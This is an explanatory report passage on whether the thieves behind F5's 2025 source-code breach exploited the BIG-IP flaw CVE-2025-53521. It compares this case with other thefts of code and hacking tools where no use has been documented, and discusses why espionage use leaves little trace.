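In March 2026, F5 received new information and reclassified the flaw as one that let an outsider run commands on the system without logging in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting it. CISA gave federal agencies until March 30, three days after its warning, to deal with the risk. F5's security chief had written in October that the company knew of no undisclosed flaw of this severity, though one of the flaws it had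 just published turned out to be that serious.

The attackers kept some of their malware only in memory, where a search of the disk would miss it, and altered the tool that BIG-IP uses to check its own files. The Stack saw the techniques as a sign of sophistication and noted that the attacks came five months after F5 admitted the breach, but did not claim that the same group was responsible.

Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* went further and concluded that the attackers "appear to have used the stolen data". This is plausible because F5 published the flaw along with others that the thieves had read about, and hackers with the source code might have worked out how dangerous it was before F5 did.

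But once F5 had released its fix, any skilled hacker could compare the old and new versions of the software to find what had changed, and five months was plenty of time to do so. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in F5 BIG-IP Access Policy Manager* attributes the exploitation only to "a threat actor".

The date when someone first exploited the flaw would help settle the question, but F5's advisory does not include it. If the exploitation began before October 15, 2025, the thieves would be the obvious suspects, because few others knew about the flaw. Help Net Security also reported that the thieves may have installed BRICKSTORM on the systems of F5's customers, which would be a separate use of their access.

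Less evidence supports two older suspicions. The first is that Storm-0558's 2021 intrusion at Microsoft was linked to the theft of the signing key. Microsoft has produced no specific evidence of this. The second concerns Google's login code. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that the group thought to be responsible for Aurora had forged tokens to read people's email. The group could have learned a good deal from the code about how such tokens work, but nobody has shown that it did, or that it forged tokens for Google accounts.

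### No known use

Nobody has publicly documented any use of the following material:

- the login code from Google
- the code that the SolarWinds intruders took from Microsoft
- FireEye's hacking tools
- Cloudflare's repositories
- HPE's email
- the product code that the NSA reportedly copied from Huawei

OpenAI has found no misuse of its exposed signing certificate either, though the hackers probably never obtained it.

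Companies often look for misuse of stolen data where a spy agency would leave no trace. A week after disclosing its breach, F5 reported that it had not seen the stolen information shared publicly or on the dark web. That is some evidence against an ordinary criminal, who would want to sell the information, but not against a state, which would keep the files to itself if it planned to exploit the flaws they described.

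After the Google breach, the FBI tried a better test by checking whether people under surveillance had changed how they communicated. It found no damage, but this is not conclusive, because Chinese agents might have kept using the same accounts to hide that they knew about the surveillance.
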